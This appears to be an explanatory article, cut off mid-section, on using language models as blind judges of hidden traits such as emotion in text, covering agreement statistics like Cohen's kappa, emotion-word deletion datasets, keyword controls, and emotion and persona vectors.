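# Using a language model as a blind judge of hidden traits in text

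## How a blind model judge works and how agreement is measured

A blind model judge is a language model that reads a text and decides whether it expresses some trait, without knowing how the text was produced. A language model is a program that learns to interpret and produce text from very large amounts of writing. The trait may be an emotion, a personality feature or a sign of illness, and the text never names it. Psychologists have long asked human readers to make the same kind of judgment. A model reads faster and costs less, and a researcher can give it identical instructions ten thousand times.

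The method is part of a wider practice called "LLM-as-a-judge", in which one large language model (LLM) grades what another has written. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) describes this as the dominant way to evaluate language models, and its test of 21 judges produced about 541,000 judgments. Most such grading concerns quality, such as which of two answers is better. Judgments of a hidden trait are harder to check because the correct answer is recorded outside the text, in an instruction, a questionnaire or a medical file.

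### One study from start to finish

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a model can put anxiety into a story without mentioning it. She writes two instructions. One asks for a short scene about an anxious woman on her way to work, the other for the same scene with a calm woman, and both forbid any word for the feeling. The model that answers them is the writer, a term that covers human authors too. She runs each instruction fifty times and has 100 texts. One of the anxious scenes might read:

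> She locked the door, went down two flights, and climbed back up to look at the stove. On the bus she opened the email again. It had not changed since breakfast. She counted the stops, though she had ridden this line for nine years, and stood up two stops before her own.

No word in this invented passage names a feeling. If a reader finds anxiety in it, that comes from the second look at the stove, the reread email and the woman standing up too soon.

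Before the judge sees the texts, the researcher removes anything that reveals the answer. This includes file names, condition codes and opening lines that repeat the task, which models often write ("Here is a scene about an anxious commuter"). She also deletes words such as "nervous" or "worried" that the model used despite the instruction. Deleting these words is called a keyword control. It prevents the judge from succeeding by spotting terms for the trait, but leaves other cues, such as the stove. She then shuffles the texts and gives each one to the judge in a new session, because in a single long session the judge could compare scenes and notice that they come in two kinds.

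The judge reads each scene and answers yes or no to the question "Is the woman anxious?" The researcher then compares the 100 answers with the 100 original instructions and counts the matches. The fifty calm scenes matter as much as the anxious ones because a judge that always answers yes gets every anxious scene right and is wrong only on the calm ones.

### What the judge does not know

A judge can be blind to different things, so a study needs to specify what it withheld. A researcher can withhold the condition (the instruction or experimental group behind the text), the writer's identity (whether a patient, a student or a particular model wrote it), or the correct label. In the commuter study the condition and the correct label are the same fact, so hiding one hides the other. With human writers they are separate facts. A judge might be told that a set of diaries comes from a psychiatric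 clinic, but not which diarists have an anxiety disorder. Because the source makes symptoms more likely, the judge may well report more of them than it would for the same diaries with no source given.

Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, varied the standing instructions that a model receives before a user's request and looked at how its answers changed. Their judge, the small model Llama-3.1-8B, saw only the answer, not the instructions. It chose one of six labels, such as refusal, clarification or safe help, which the researchers picked so that a reader could tell them apart from the answer alone. The judge labelled every answer three times, using differently worded versions of the same rubric. When the three labels differed, the answer went to a panel of further judges, who were also blind to the instructions. Because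 the panel saw the earlier labels, its verdicts are not independent of them.

Naming the trait in the question also makes the judge only partly blind. A judge asked "how anxious is this woman, from 0 to 10?" isn't told which instruction produced the scene, but the question reveals what the researcher is looking for. Counting bus stops then looks like a symptom of anxiety, when the same detail could otherwise pass for boredom. The question will tend to raise the scores of calm scenes as well, so a difference between the two groups is still informative. But the researcher can no longer claim that a reader would notice the anxiety unprompted. She can partly support that claim by asking for ratings of several traits at once, including traits she never assigned, and checking that anxiety is the one whose ratings differ between the groups.

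### How the judge answers

Scoring a named trait on a scale gives the finest detail but has no built-in chance level. A mean anxiety score of 6 out of 10 for anxious scenes can't be interpreted without the mean for calm scenes. One way to create a baseline is to draw pairs of one anxious and one calm scene and count how often the anxious scene scores higher, with ties counting as half. A judge with no information would score 50% on average. When the reference is also a score, such as a questionnaire result, researchers usually report a correlation, where zero is the value expected from a judge with no information.

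When a judge chooses from a list of six labels, random guessing is right one time in six, about 17%. But if 40% of the texts carry the same label, a judge that always picks that label is right 40% of the time, so a useful judge has to exceed 40%. The difficulty of the task also depends on which labels are on the list. A judge can label the commuter correctly by elimination if the options are "anxious, joyful, furious, bored". Adding "compulsive" makes the choice harder, because the stove could point to that label too.

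*Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026) gives an example of such a list. Its experiments disrupt a model's internal workings until its stories resemble the speech of people with aphasia, a loss of language after brain injury. Experts then sort the stories into five classes. One class combines conduction and anomic aphasia, because free speech rarely separates them and clinicians rely on a repetition test to tell them apart. Another class, "model scrambles", is for the stray brackets and loops that no patient produces. Without it, the experts would have to label such output as control speech or some form of aphasia.

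In a matching task, the judge receives a text and several profiles, and picks the profile that best fits the writer. With five profiles, a random guess is right 20% of the time. If the judge must pair a batch of texts with an equal number of profiles, using each profile once, random pairing yields one correct match on average, whatever the batch size. The judge doesn't have to name the trait, but profiles usually differ in many ways, so a correct match doesn't show which difference the judge relied on. For example, it might match a text that mentions a bus to a profile that mentions a long commute, without detecting the hidden trait.

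The order of the options can also bias the result. Norman and colleagues measured this on a related task, comparing two answers for quality. They showed each pair in both orders and recorded how far the share of wins for the answer shown first differed from one half. The difference was 0.002 for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.192 for Alibaba's small Qwen 3 8B, which means that Qwen favoured one position about 69% of the time. The experiment did not test judgments of hidden traits, but showing the profiles in more than one order takes little extra work and guards against the same bias.

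### Where the correct label comes from

The label against which researchers check the judge is the reference label, and its origin decides what a match can prove.

In the commuter study, the judge's answers are compared with the instructions given to the writer, and the researcher knows for certain which instruction went with which text. Agreement shows that the instruction affected the text and that the judge detected the effect, but not that human readers would find the woman anxious or that the writer felt anything. Disagreement is harder to interpret, since the writer may have failed to convey the trait or the judge may have failed to detect it.

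Self-report labels, usually taken from a questionnaire that the writer fills in, describe the writer. A match between these labels and the judge's ratings is evidence that the judge can infer how people describe themselves. However, people misjudge themselves, and an anxious person can write a page that shows no anxiety, so a low score doesn't necessarily mean the judge read the text badly.

Comparing the judge's answers with readers' impressions tests instead whether the judge reads as people do. This is the right comparison for a claim about what a text conveys, but it gives only weak support to a claim about the writer. For example, ten readers and a model may all find the commuter anxious when the scene's writer was only describing a habit.

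An expert diagnosis carries the most authority, but what it can validate depends on the information the expert had. A clinician who interviewed and tested the patient used information that no transcript contains, so a judge that sees only the transcript cannot be expected to match her in every case. If she read the same transcript, the comparison is fairer, but it tests only whether the judge reads transcripts as clinicians do. The aphasia experts had to work from transcripts because the "patients" were models.

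Medical researchers have long faced this problem. *Measuring agreement of administrative data with chart data* notes that epidemiologists rarely have a true gold standard, a measure that fully reflects the truth, so they use something close to it, such as a second reading of the hospital chart or the patient's own account. The validity they measure therefore depends on how accurate that substitute is.

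### Reliability and validity

Labels are reliable if different raters, or the same rater on different occasions, give a text the same label. They are valid if they measure the trait they are meant to measure. Labels can be reliable without being valid, because two judges can agree and both be wrong. *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables* treats agreement with another rater as reliability and agreement with a gold standard as validity, which works when the gold standard is itself accurate.

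A model can be consistent and still be a poor judge. A judge that always chose the first answer, whatever it contained, would be perfectly consistent. Norman and colleagues ran the same items several times at temperature 0, the setting at which a model always chooses its most probable output, and Qwen 3 8B reached a test–retest reliability of 0.992 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Of the judges they tested for repeatability, it was the most repeatable and also had the strongest preference for answers in a particular position.

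The same can happen with a hidden trait. A judge might label a scene anxious whenever someone checks a stove, and its answers would never vary. If the writer model happens to put a stove in most of its anxious scenes and in none of its calm ones, the judge will also agree well with the reference labels. The researcher will then see high consistency and high agreement, even though the judge is only detecting stoves. She will find this out when she tries texts by another writer, or calm scenes with a stove in them.

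### Agreement beyond chance

Raw agreement is the share of texts on which two raters give the same label, and some of it happens by chance. *Measurement in Health and Disease* describes a panel of doctors who reviewed caesarean sections and marked each as appropriate or not; pairs of reviewers agreed on 60% to 82.5% of cases. Two reviewers who tossed coins would agree half the time, and two who each marked a random 80% of cases "appropriate" would agree on 68% of them (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2).

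Cohen's kappa takes the free agreement out:

kappa = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

The term p_o is the observed raw agreement. To get p_e, the agreement expected by chance, researchers multiply the two raters' shares of texts given each label, then add up the products. The denominator is the largest possible improvement on chance. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for agreement at chance level, and negative for agreement below chance. When researchers compare a judge with reference labels, they treat the reference as one of the raters.

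The table shows this calculation for three sets of 100 texts. It also gives the judge's sensitivity (the share of texts with the trait that the judge marks as having it) and its false-positive rate (the share of texts without the trait that the judge marks as having it).

| | Balanced set | Rare-trait set | Rare trait, balanced-set error rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes from both | 40 | 5 | 8 |
| No from both | 40 | 85 | 72 |
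| Yes from the reference only | 10 | 5 | 2 |
| Yes from the judge only | 10 | 5 | 18 |
| Raw agreement (p_o) | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| Chance agreement (p_e) | 0.50 | 0.82 | 0.69 |
| Kappa | 0.60 | 0.44 | 0.35 |
| Sensitivity | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| False-positive rate | 0.20 | 0.06 | 0.20 |

In the balanced set, which could be the commuter study, the judge and the reference each have 50 yes labels. Chance agreement is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.50, so kappa is (0.80 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.60. In the rare-trait set, each has only 10 yes labels. Chance agreement is 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.82, so kappa is (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.44. Raw agreement is ten points higher than in the balanced set, but kappa is lower. Kappa is useful because it distinguishes this judge from one that answers no to all 100 texts in the rare-trait set, which also has a raw agreement of 0.90 but a kappa of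 0.

At the extreme, when every text has the same reference label, kappa can't distinguish good judges from bad ones. Norman and colleagues describe this problem in RewardBench, a collection of better and worse answers whose standard loading script puts the better answer first in every pair. With that ordering, kappa is 0 for every judge. After they randomised the order, the same judges scored between 0.616 and 0.898. A researcher who showed her judge only anxious scenes would have the same problem.

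### The dispute over prevalence

Prevalence is the share of texts that have the trait. It is 50% in the balanced set and 10% in the other two. The last column shows the effect of prevalence alone. The judge has the same sensitivity and false-positive rate there as in the balanced set, but kappa drops from 0.60 to 0.35. The rare-trait set does not isolate this effect, because the judge also behaves differently on it, missing half of the anxious texts.

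Signal detection theory, which comes from the study of perception and which Gupta and Tanwisuth applied to models that refuse requests, separates a judge's ability to tell two kinds of case apart from its tendency to answer yes. The ability, d′, is z(sensitivity) − z(false-positive rate), where z converts a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve. d′ is 1.68 for the balanced set and 1.59 for the rare-trait set. This suggests that the two judges are about equally good at telling anxious texts from calm ones, and that the one in the rare-trait set is just less inclined to answer yes. The rare-trait set has too few anxious texts to be sure, because five hits out of ten are compatible with a true sensitivity anywhere from about 0.2 to 0.8.

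Jacob Cohen proposed kappa in *A Coefficient of Agreement for Nominal Scales* (1960), for two raters who work independently and may use the labels at different rates. *The Measurement of Observer Agreement for Categorical Data* (Landis and Koch, 1977) called values from 0.41 to 0.60 "moderate", from 0.61 to 0.80 "substantial" and anything higher "almost perfect", with "fair" and "slight" below. Landis and Koch introduced these labels to discuss one example, in which two neurologists diagnosed multiple sclerosis, and they admitted that the divisions were "clearly arbitrary". *Beyond kappa* (Banerjee, Capozzoli and colleagues, 1999) notes that the literature adopted them as standards anyway. Agreement counts as "moderate" on both the balanced set and the rare-trait set, which hides the fact that one judge found four out of five anxious texts and the other found half.

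Feinstein and Cicchetti (1990), in *High agreement but low Kappa*, state the objection as two paradoxes. First, kappa can be low even when raw agreement is high if one label dominates, as in the rare-trait set. Second, at the same raw agreement, kappa can be higher for two raters who use the labels at different rates than for two who use them at the same rates, so the mismatch seems to raise the score. *A formal proof of a paradox associated with Cohen's kappa* (2010) proves the second paradox for any number of categories.

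Byrt, Bishop and Carlin (1993) treated prevalence and rater bias as separate influences, and for yes-or-no labels a little algebra shows how each of them acts. Let P be the share of joint yes labels minus the share of joint no labels, and let B be the difference between the two kinds of disagreement, again as shares. Then

kappa = (2p_o − 1 − P² + B²) / (1 − P² + B²)

An uneven mix of texts increases P² and lowers kappa, while uneven disagreement increases B² and raises kappa. If all 20 disagreements in the balanced set were texts that only the judge marked, kappa would rise from 0.60 to 0.62. Setting P and B to zero gives 2p_o − 1, which is called the prevalence- and bias-adjusted kappa (PABAK).

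The effect can be large in real data. *Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology* describes two examiners who agreed on 53 of 60 eyes, or 88%. Kappa was just 0.18 because 52 of those agreements were "yes" and one was "no". If the agreements had been split 27 to 26 and the disagreements had stayed the same, kappa would have been 0.77.

PABAK is raw agreement on a different scale, so it has the same fault that kappa was meant to correct. In the rare-trait set, the judge that answers no to everything scores 0.80 on it. *Virtual audits of the urban streetscape*, a study of how well raters agree on features of streets, reports PABAK beside kappa for this reason and warns that the two do not measure the same agreement. Vach and Gerke make a similar point in *Gwet's AC1 is not a substitute for Cohen's kappa* about AC1, another popular alternative, which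 compares raw agreement with a quite different baseline.

When nearly every text lacks the trait, agreeing is easy, so it is reasonable for kappa to give little credit for it. Kappa also depends on the texts being judged, so it should not be treated as a fixed property of the judge. Banerjee and colleagues stress that the same raters can produce different values in two populations, and they advise looking first at how often each rater uses each label. For a hidden trait, that means publishing the counts of true positives, false positives, true negatives and false negatives. Readers can use these four counts to calculate kappa, sensitivity and the false-positive rate, and to estimate how the results would change with a different mix of texts.

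Large gaps between raw agreement and kappa need the same care, because two agreement figures are comparable only if they cover the same texts. Norman and colleagues recommend kappa as the headline figure, and they report that raw agreement exceeded it by 34 to 41 percentage points for every judge on MT-Bench, a set of paired answers with human preferences. They attribute the gap to chance and write that 85% agreement corresponds to a kappa of about 0.48, but the formula gives 0.78 with their own chance level of one third. Their raw figure leaves out the pairs that people called a tie, which presumably accounts for much of the remaining gap.

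### Other agreement measures

Basic kappa compares two raters and treats every disagreement as equally bad. Landis and Koch's neurologists chose among certain, probable, possible and doubtful multiple sclerosis, and a split between "certain" and "probable" matters less than one between "certain" and "doubtful". *Weighted kappa* (Cohen, 1968) introduced a version of kappa that gives partial credit for near misses, using weights that the researcher should fix before seeing the data.

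Fleiss' kappa extends the idea to several raters but, according to *Measuring agreement among several raters classifying subjects*, has the same problem with prevalence. Krippendorff's alpha also handles more than two raters and works with plain labels, ordered categories and numerical scores, which makes it convenient for repeated runs of one judge.

For numerical scores, many studies use the intraclass correlation, which is roughly the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between texts rather than from differences between raters or noise. One version measures consistency and another measures absolute agreement. A judge that scores every scene exactly two points higher than the clinician is perfectly consistent with her but never gives the same score, so the coefficient is hard to interpret unless the study reports which version it used.

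## Emotional texts with the emotion words removed

One way to get a text with a hidden emotion is to take a text that names the emotion and delete the word. Klinger, De Clercq and colleagues (2018), in *IEST*, did this to 191,731 tweets for the Implicit Emotion Shared Task, a competition in which research teams built systems to solve the same problem and the organisers gave every system the same test. Each system had to say whether the missing word expressed anger, disgust, fear, joy, sadness or surprise. Most entries were classifiers trained only for this task, so the technology is out of date. But the results are still useful for seeing what deleting a word achieves, because the organisers published the counts of right and wrong answers and also gave the task to people.

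### The deleted word as a label

The organisers searched Twitter for 21 emotion words, such as "furious", "scared" and "happy", followed immediately by "that", "because" or "when". The text after these linking words usually describes the cause of the emotion, which helps a reader infer the emotion. They dropped tweets with more than one emotion word, replaced the emotion word in the rest with a placeholder, and sampled these tweets so that the six emotions were about equally common. Teams trained their systems on 153,383 tweets, tried them out on 9,591 more, and submitted answers for a final 28,757. One tweet reads "It's … when you feel like you are invisible to others", and most people would probably fill the gap with "sad".

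The deleted word is a convenient reference label because it takes almost no effort to collect and comes from the author, not from a reader's guess. But it only shows which word was removed. In another tweet, the missing word describes the emotion of the author's stepmother, who "got so …" when she came home from work and found that the boys had not gone to Austin with the author. Authors also use "disgusting" as a strong word for other bad feelings, and the search counted mentions of the film title *Fast and Furious* as anger.

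Some tweets labeled "joy" originally contained the word "unhappy". The search did not check for a space before the emotion word, so it could find "happy" inside "unhappy" and delete it, leaving "un" before the gap. Klinger and colleagues removed only some of the faulty tweets during the contest, and they report that several of the joy tweets that every system got right have "un" before the gap. The systems had learned to associate "un" with the label "joy", so their answers were counted as correct when they predicted joy for unhappy authors.

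### How systems and people scored

The organisers ranked the systems by macro F1, the unweighted average of the F1 scores for the six emotions. The F1 score for fear, for example, combines precision, the share of a system's "fear" answers that are correct, with recall, another name for sensitivity. It equals 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), so it is low if either precision or recall is low.

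The organisers' baseline, a simple classifier that looked only at which words and two-word sequences a tweet contained, scored 59.9%. Thirty teams took part, and the best reached 71.5%. *Amobee at IEST 2018* (Rozental, Fleischer and Kelrich, 2018) describes the winning system. The team trained a language model on a very large collection of tweets, used it to estimate how likely words for each emotion were to fill the gap, and combined its estimates with those of other classifiers. This treats the task partly as guessing a missing word, which language models already learn to do in training and which overlaps with reading an emotion but isn't the same skill.

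Klinger and colleagues also gave 900 of the tweets to readers on a crowdsourcing site, with at least three readers for each tweet. The readers' macro F1 was 45%. Cohen's kappa between their answers and the deleted words, calculated from the published counts, is 0.36, compared with 0.66 for the winning system on the full test set. But the 900 tweets were harder than average, since the baseline also did worse on them. Averaged over the three linking words, the baseline, a simple word count, got about 54% of these tweets right, and the readers got 47%.

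The readers and the baseline seem to have used different cues. When the word after the gap was "that", the readers did worst (41% right) and the baseline did best (60%). Klinger and colleagues suspect the systems picked up small regularities, such as the function words next to the gap. For example, "surprising" fits in "it's … that", but "afraid" hardly does, whatever the rest of the tweet is about. A system can learn many such patterns from 150,000 labelled tweets, while the readers had very little feedback to learn from.

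The disgust tweets show the problem with the label. Readers recognised only 15% of them, and called them anger about twice as often as disgust. A judge that read tweets exactly as people do would therefore get most of these wrong. A judge that beats people on this task is not necessarily better at reading emotion, because it may just be better at guessing the removed word.

### Recent language models on similar texts

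In *Fluent but Unfeeling*, Shu, Joshi and colleagues (2025) gave 14 language models, including GPT-4o, a longer and harder version of the task. They collected 33,679 Reddit posts in which the author used a phrase such as "I feel" or "I am" with an emotion word, deleted that word, and asked the models to supply it. This avoids the stepmother problem, since the authors named their own emotions. There were 251 possible words. Accuracy on the exact word was low, although some models captured the basic emotions even when they chose a different word. Exact matching is a strict standard, because "scared" counts as wrong if the author wrote "afraid".

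Deleting one word also leaves other emotion words in place. Shu and colleagues print two example posts. The first has "afraid" deleted but still contains "now am scared" a little later. The second has "panicked" and "depressed" deleted but still mentions "my depression". The 2018 tweets had a milder form of this problem. One participant noticed that some still contained other emotion words.

*Chiaroscuro for Emotions* (2026) comes closer to testing a blind judge. Its 1,000 sentences contain no explicit emotional cues. Human readers labeled them, and the researchers resolved disagreements. The seven models' macro F1 scores ranged from 59.9% to 67.3%, with GPT-5.5 scoring highest. GPT-5.5 overused some labels, including "relief". It found 95.9% of the sentences about relief, but only 42.2% of its "relief" answers were correct. The paper suggests that fear is easier to identify than joy because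 fear requires an active threat, whereas joy is a default reading that competes with every other positive emotion.

These scores aren't comparable with the 71.5% from 2018, because the reference labels differ and the 2018 systems were trained on tweets from the same collection. But the newer test, unlike the tweet test, can show whether a model's judgments of emotion match people's.

### Stories written under a ban

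A researcher can forbid the writer to use certain words, as in the commuter study, instead of deleting them afterwards. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) at the AI company Anthropic did this on a large scale in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*. They asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 for stories of about one paragraph in which a character feels one of 171 emotions, with 12 stories for each emotion on each of 100 topics, or about 205,000 in total. The instructions banned the emotion word and its direct synonyms, so Claude had to convey the feeling through actions, sensations, dialogue, thoughts and the situation.

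No judge labelled these stories. The researchers checked ten for each of thirty emotions by hand and used the full set to study the model's internal workings. As the model processed each story, they recorded its activations, the numbers that its internal units produce for each piece of text. For each emotion, they averaged the activations over all its stories, subtracted the average across emotions, and then removed the main patterns of variation found in neutral texts. The result is a direction in the space of possible activations, which they call an emotion vector. If the activations for a new text point strongly along the "sad" vector, the researchers take this as a sign that the model is representing sadness, a kind of inference known as decoding.

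The ban on emotion words matters because the vectors are supposed to capture the concept of an emotion, not its name. If every sad story contained the word "sad", the researchers could not tell whether a vector had captured the concept or just the word.

The results can also depend on which model writes the stories. *Where Do Models Find Happiness?* (van der Ben, Baur and colleagues, 2026) repeated the protocol with two small open models, Apertus-8B and Gemma-4-E4B. Each model wrote a set of stories and processed both sets. The paper then compared the emotion vectors with human ratings of the emotion words. Ratings of how pleasant an emotion is could be recovered in every combination, with correlations that peaked above 0.7. Recovery of arousal, meaning how intense or agitated an emotion is, depended on the writer. Correlations peaked at 0.45 and 0.41 in the two models with Gemma's stories,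 and at 0.17 and 0.21 with Apertus's.

Both models showed the same difference, so the cause is probably in the stories. Likewise, if a judge can't tell excited characters from contented ones, the writer may not have made them distinguishable in the text.

### What word associations can recover

Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, used static word vectors to test how much of the decoding result is possible from vocabulary alone. A static word vector is a list of numbers, here 300, that summarises which other words a word tends to appear near in a large body of text. Words that tend to appear near similar words have similar vectors. Each word has one vector for all its uses, so "sharp" has the same vector in "a sharp pain" and "a sharp suit". Barenholtz represented each story by the average of its words' vectors. This discards word order, so "the dog bit the man"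 and "the man bit the dog" have the same average.

Anthropic had not released its stories, so Barenholtz used a replication in which another model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, wrote stories for 12 emotions under the same instructions. The ban did not work well by itself. Of the 1,300 generated texts, which included some neutral dialogues, 493 were discarded, almost all because they named an emotion. Of the texts that remained, 709 were stories.

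Barenholtz built a direction for each emotion the way Anthropic's team did, but with averaged word vectors instead of activations, and held out a quarter of the topics for testing. Barenholtz then assigned each of the 188 test stories to the emotion whose direction gave it the highest score. This was right 41% to 51% of the time, depending on which of three published sets of word vectors was used. Guessing uniformly at random would be right 8.3% of the time, and always choosing the most common emotion would be right 11.2% of the time. A version that used only the vectors for the twelve emotion words, without any stories, was still right 28% to 33% of the time.

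Barenholtz also reports the AUC, or area under the curve, which measures how well a score separates two groups without choosing a cut-off. The curve plots sensitivity against the false-positive rate as the cut-off changes. The AUC equals how often a story with the emotion scores higher than one without it, as in the pairwise comparison of anxious and calm scenes. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The story directions had an average AUC of 0.84 to 0.88.

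Stories by a model told to avoid certain words might be unusual, so Barenholtz repeated the analysis on Reddit comments that human readers had labelled with 27 emotions. The average AUC was 0.79 to 0.82. Barenholtz then removed every comment that contained any of 244 emotion names, synonyms and related forms. This eliminated about a quarter of the comments but lowered the AUC by only about 0.01, to between 0.78 and 0.81.

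The lesson of Barenholtz's result for judges is that banning a word from a text leaves in the words that usually accompany it. Barenholtz gives the example of Anthropic's sample story for "desperate", in which a man faces arrest, has no job and has lost his wife. The story never uses the word, but it contains many words that occur near "desperate" in other texts. Someone with a record of which words go together could link the story to desperation without understanding the plot. The result does not show that a judge relies on these associations when it reads a story, because both Barenholtz and Anthropic's team decoded representations and neither tested a judge. It also does not measure how much of Anthropic's finding the associations explain, because the stories and their writer were different.

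### Keyword controls from weakest to strongest

Keyword controls differ in how much information they leave for the judge. Researchers adapt them to the material, for instance by masking words in people's essays or searching generated life stories for phrases copied from a questionnaire. The table orders the main types by strength.

| Control | What the researcher does | What can still give the answer away |
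|---|---|---|
| Banned words | Forbids or deletes the name of the trait | Synonyms, and the name itself if the writer ignores the ban |
| Synonym list | Removes texts that contain the name, a synonym or a related form | Other emotional words, such as "tears" |
| Emotion lexicon | Checks the texts against general lists of emotional words | Objects and events, such as an urn |
| Word-vector baseline | Measures how well averaged word vectors predict the label | The same objects and events, but the researcher knows how much they reveal |
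| Near-identical wording | Writes texts that differ in meaning but hardly in words | Very little apart from the meaning |

*Whether, Not Which* (Keeman, 2026) gives a careful example of the lexicon step. Keeman, a clinical psychologist, wrote 96 short vignettes to evoke eight emotions without emotion words, sentiment phrases or descriptions of anyone's inner state. One describes a kitchen table set for two, with an untouched plate, cold coffee, a photo and a small urn. Keeman placed each emotion in three settings to avoid confusing it with a topic. Grief, for instance, follows a death, a ruined career or the end of a relationship. Keeman then checked the vignettes against lists of about 20 to 25 words for each of six emotions, plus longer lists of positive and negative words. The great majority contained no emotion word from the lists.

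However, a lexicon only finds the words it contains. Keeman's lists covered anger, fear, sadness, joy, disgust and surprise, but not admiration or vigilance, two of the eight emotions in the vignettes. An emotion lexicon is also unlikely to contain words like "urn", which can suggest an emotion without naming it.

Keeman used the vignettes to study activations in six small open models, again without a judge. Probes, which are simple classifiers applied to a model's activations, separated emotional vignettes from neutral ones almost perfectly, with an AUC of about 1.00 in every model. When the probes had to identify which of the eight emotions a vignette expressed, the AUC was 0.93 to 0.99, compared with about 1.00 for texts that named their emotions. The drop was largest in the smallest models. A judge may also detect that a scene is emotional more reliably than it can identify the emotion.

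Keeman concludes that the results "falsify the keyword-spotting hypothesis". That is fair if keywords are names for emotions, but the vignettes still contain words that can be associated with emotion, such as those for the urn and the untouched plate. Keeman ruled out one alternative, that the probes were responding to vivid writing. The probes gave neutral stories with the same amount of sensory detail an average probability of 0.04 of being emotional, compared with 0.999 for the emotional vignettes. But the neutral stories also use a different vocabulary, so this check doesn't rule out word associations.

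A word-vector baseline measures how much word associations contribute. Barenholtz applied one to sentences from another study that describe either pain or something else, such as fear. An independent review had found that keyword counts separated the two groups with an AUC of 0.73 at best, and concluded that vocabulary did not explain the difference. Averaged word vectors reached 0.85 to 0.88 on the same sentences, and the activations of 25 language models reached 0.91 to 1.00. Word associations therefore closed about half the gap between the keyword counts and the models.

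A researcher would score the judge and this baseline on the same test texts and report the difference. The baseline learns from labelled texts by the same writer, so it can exploit a habit such as putting a stove in every anxious scene, while the judge usually gets no labelled examples. A judge that scores below the baseline may therefore still be good at recognizing emotion. Scoring above it does not prove that the judge uses more than word associations, because static vectors capture those associations only crudely, which is why Barenholtz calls the results a lower bound.

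The strictest control changes the meaning and keeps the words almost the same. Sofroniew and colleagues used the sentence "I just took {X} mg of tylenol for my back pain" (Tylenol is a painkiller) and changed only the dose, from safe to dangerous. The activations along the emotion vectors changed with it. Barenholtz accepts that averaged word vectors cannot test these results. One weakness remains if every sentence works in the same direction, because a judge could simply treat a larger number as worse news. A set of four sentences avoids this:

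- The vet said the dog had ten days left.
- The vet said the dog had ten years left.
- The lawyer said the prisoner had ten days left.
- The lawyer said the prisoner had ten years left.

The first and last sentences contain the bad news. No method that gives each word a fixed score and adds them up can sort these sentences correctly. To rate the first as sadder than the second, it must give "days" a sadder score than "years", but for the prisoner it must do the opposite. Averaged word vectors scored along a single direction have this limitation. A judge that gets all four right must have combined "days" or "years" with who was waiting. Such texts are short and artificial, so success on them does not show that a judge can read a whole story.

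### When associated words are a fair cue

It may seem unfair to criticise a judge for relying on words associated with an emotion, since writers convey grief through details such as urns and untouched plates, and readers recognise it from those details. Removing every word that tends to appear near "grief" would leave no story to judge.

The objection is right when the claim is about what a text conveys. If a researcher wants to show that readers can perceive grief in a story that never names it, and the story conveys that grief through an urn, the judge should be able to use the urn. She still needs evidence that people pick up the same cues as the judge. In the tweet contest they often did not, and the systems scored better than the readers, apparently in part by using patterns unrelated to what the tweets conveyed. *Chiaroscuro for Emotions* avoids this problem by taking its reference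 labels from readers.

When the claim is that a model represents the concept of grief, the same vocabulary is a confound, a second explanation that the experiment can't separate from the first. Averaged word vectors produce much of the same decoding result without processing the text, so decoding alone can't show that a model has more than word associations. Better evidence comes from texts with near-identical wording, or from steering, in which researchers add an emotion vector to a model's activations and see whether its behaviour changes. Sofroniew and colleagues steered a model that had to choose between pairs of activities. Adding the "blissful" vector while the model processed an activity made it more likely to prefer that activity, and adding the "hostile" vector made it less likely, which word vectors don't explain.

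Many researchers who use a judge make a claim somewhere between these two. They expect the judge to work on texts that differ from the ones they tested, but they don't need to know whether it has a concept of grief. A judge that relies on words associated with grief can meet that expectation as long as the new texts use those words in the usual way. Barenholtz recommends tests in which the words suggest one answer and the content another, and such a test is easy to write for a judge. For example, a man who hated his father inherits the house, moves the urn to the garage and whistles while he measures the rooms for new carpet. If the judge labels him as grieving, its scores on ordinary funeral scenes overstate how well it reads emotion.

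## Scoring a model's responses for an induced trait

A persona vector is a direction in a model's activations that corresponds to a character trait, such as malice or sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear). Research on persona vectors uses a judge at almost every step, whereas Keeman, Barenholtz and Anthropic's team all looked for traits in a model's activations without one. Chen, Arditi and colleagues introduced the method in *Persona Vectors* (2025), and other teams have since reused their judge with small changes. The researcher induces a trait in a model by instructing it, steering it or fine-tuning it (training it further on selected examples). A second model then scores each answer from 0 to 100 for how strongly it shows the trait.

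### Why the method needs a judge

Izawa, Minegishi and colleagues (2026) describe the procedure in *Steering at the Source*. The model answers 20 questions under five pairs of instructions, which gives 200 answers. In each pair, one instruction is to show the trait and the other is to answer in a neutral or opposite manner. The researcher averages the model's activations over each kind of answer, and the difference between the two averages is the persona vector. To test the vector, she steers the model with it as the model answers 20 new questions, and the judge scores those answers.

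A judge is useful even when building the vector, because models don't always express the trait they are told to. In *Implicit Personality Representations in Humans and LLMs*, Geng, Abend and colleagues (2026) asked Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, to respond to everyday situations as someone at one end of a personality scale, such as joyful–miserable. On 18 of the 54 scales with a morally bad end, the judge found that end clearly expressed in fewer than ten of 150 responses, which they attribute to the model's safety training. The problem disappeared when the instruction also named a fictional character known for the trait, such as Petyr Baelish from *Game of Thrones* for cunning.

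Researchers therefore use the judge to discard unsuitable answers before they calculate the vector. In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) kept only answers that scored above 50 for both the trait and coherence.

The same judge then measures the vector's effect, which makes the method partly circular. Suppose the judge scores sarcasm as malice. Sarcastic answers would pass the filter and shape the vector, steering would make the model more sarcastic, and the judge would give higher malice scores. The results would look consistent, and only a check by people or by a different kind of measure could reveal the mistake.

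### What the judge sees

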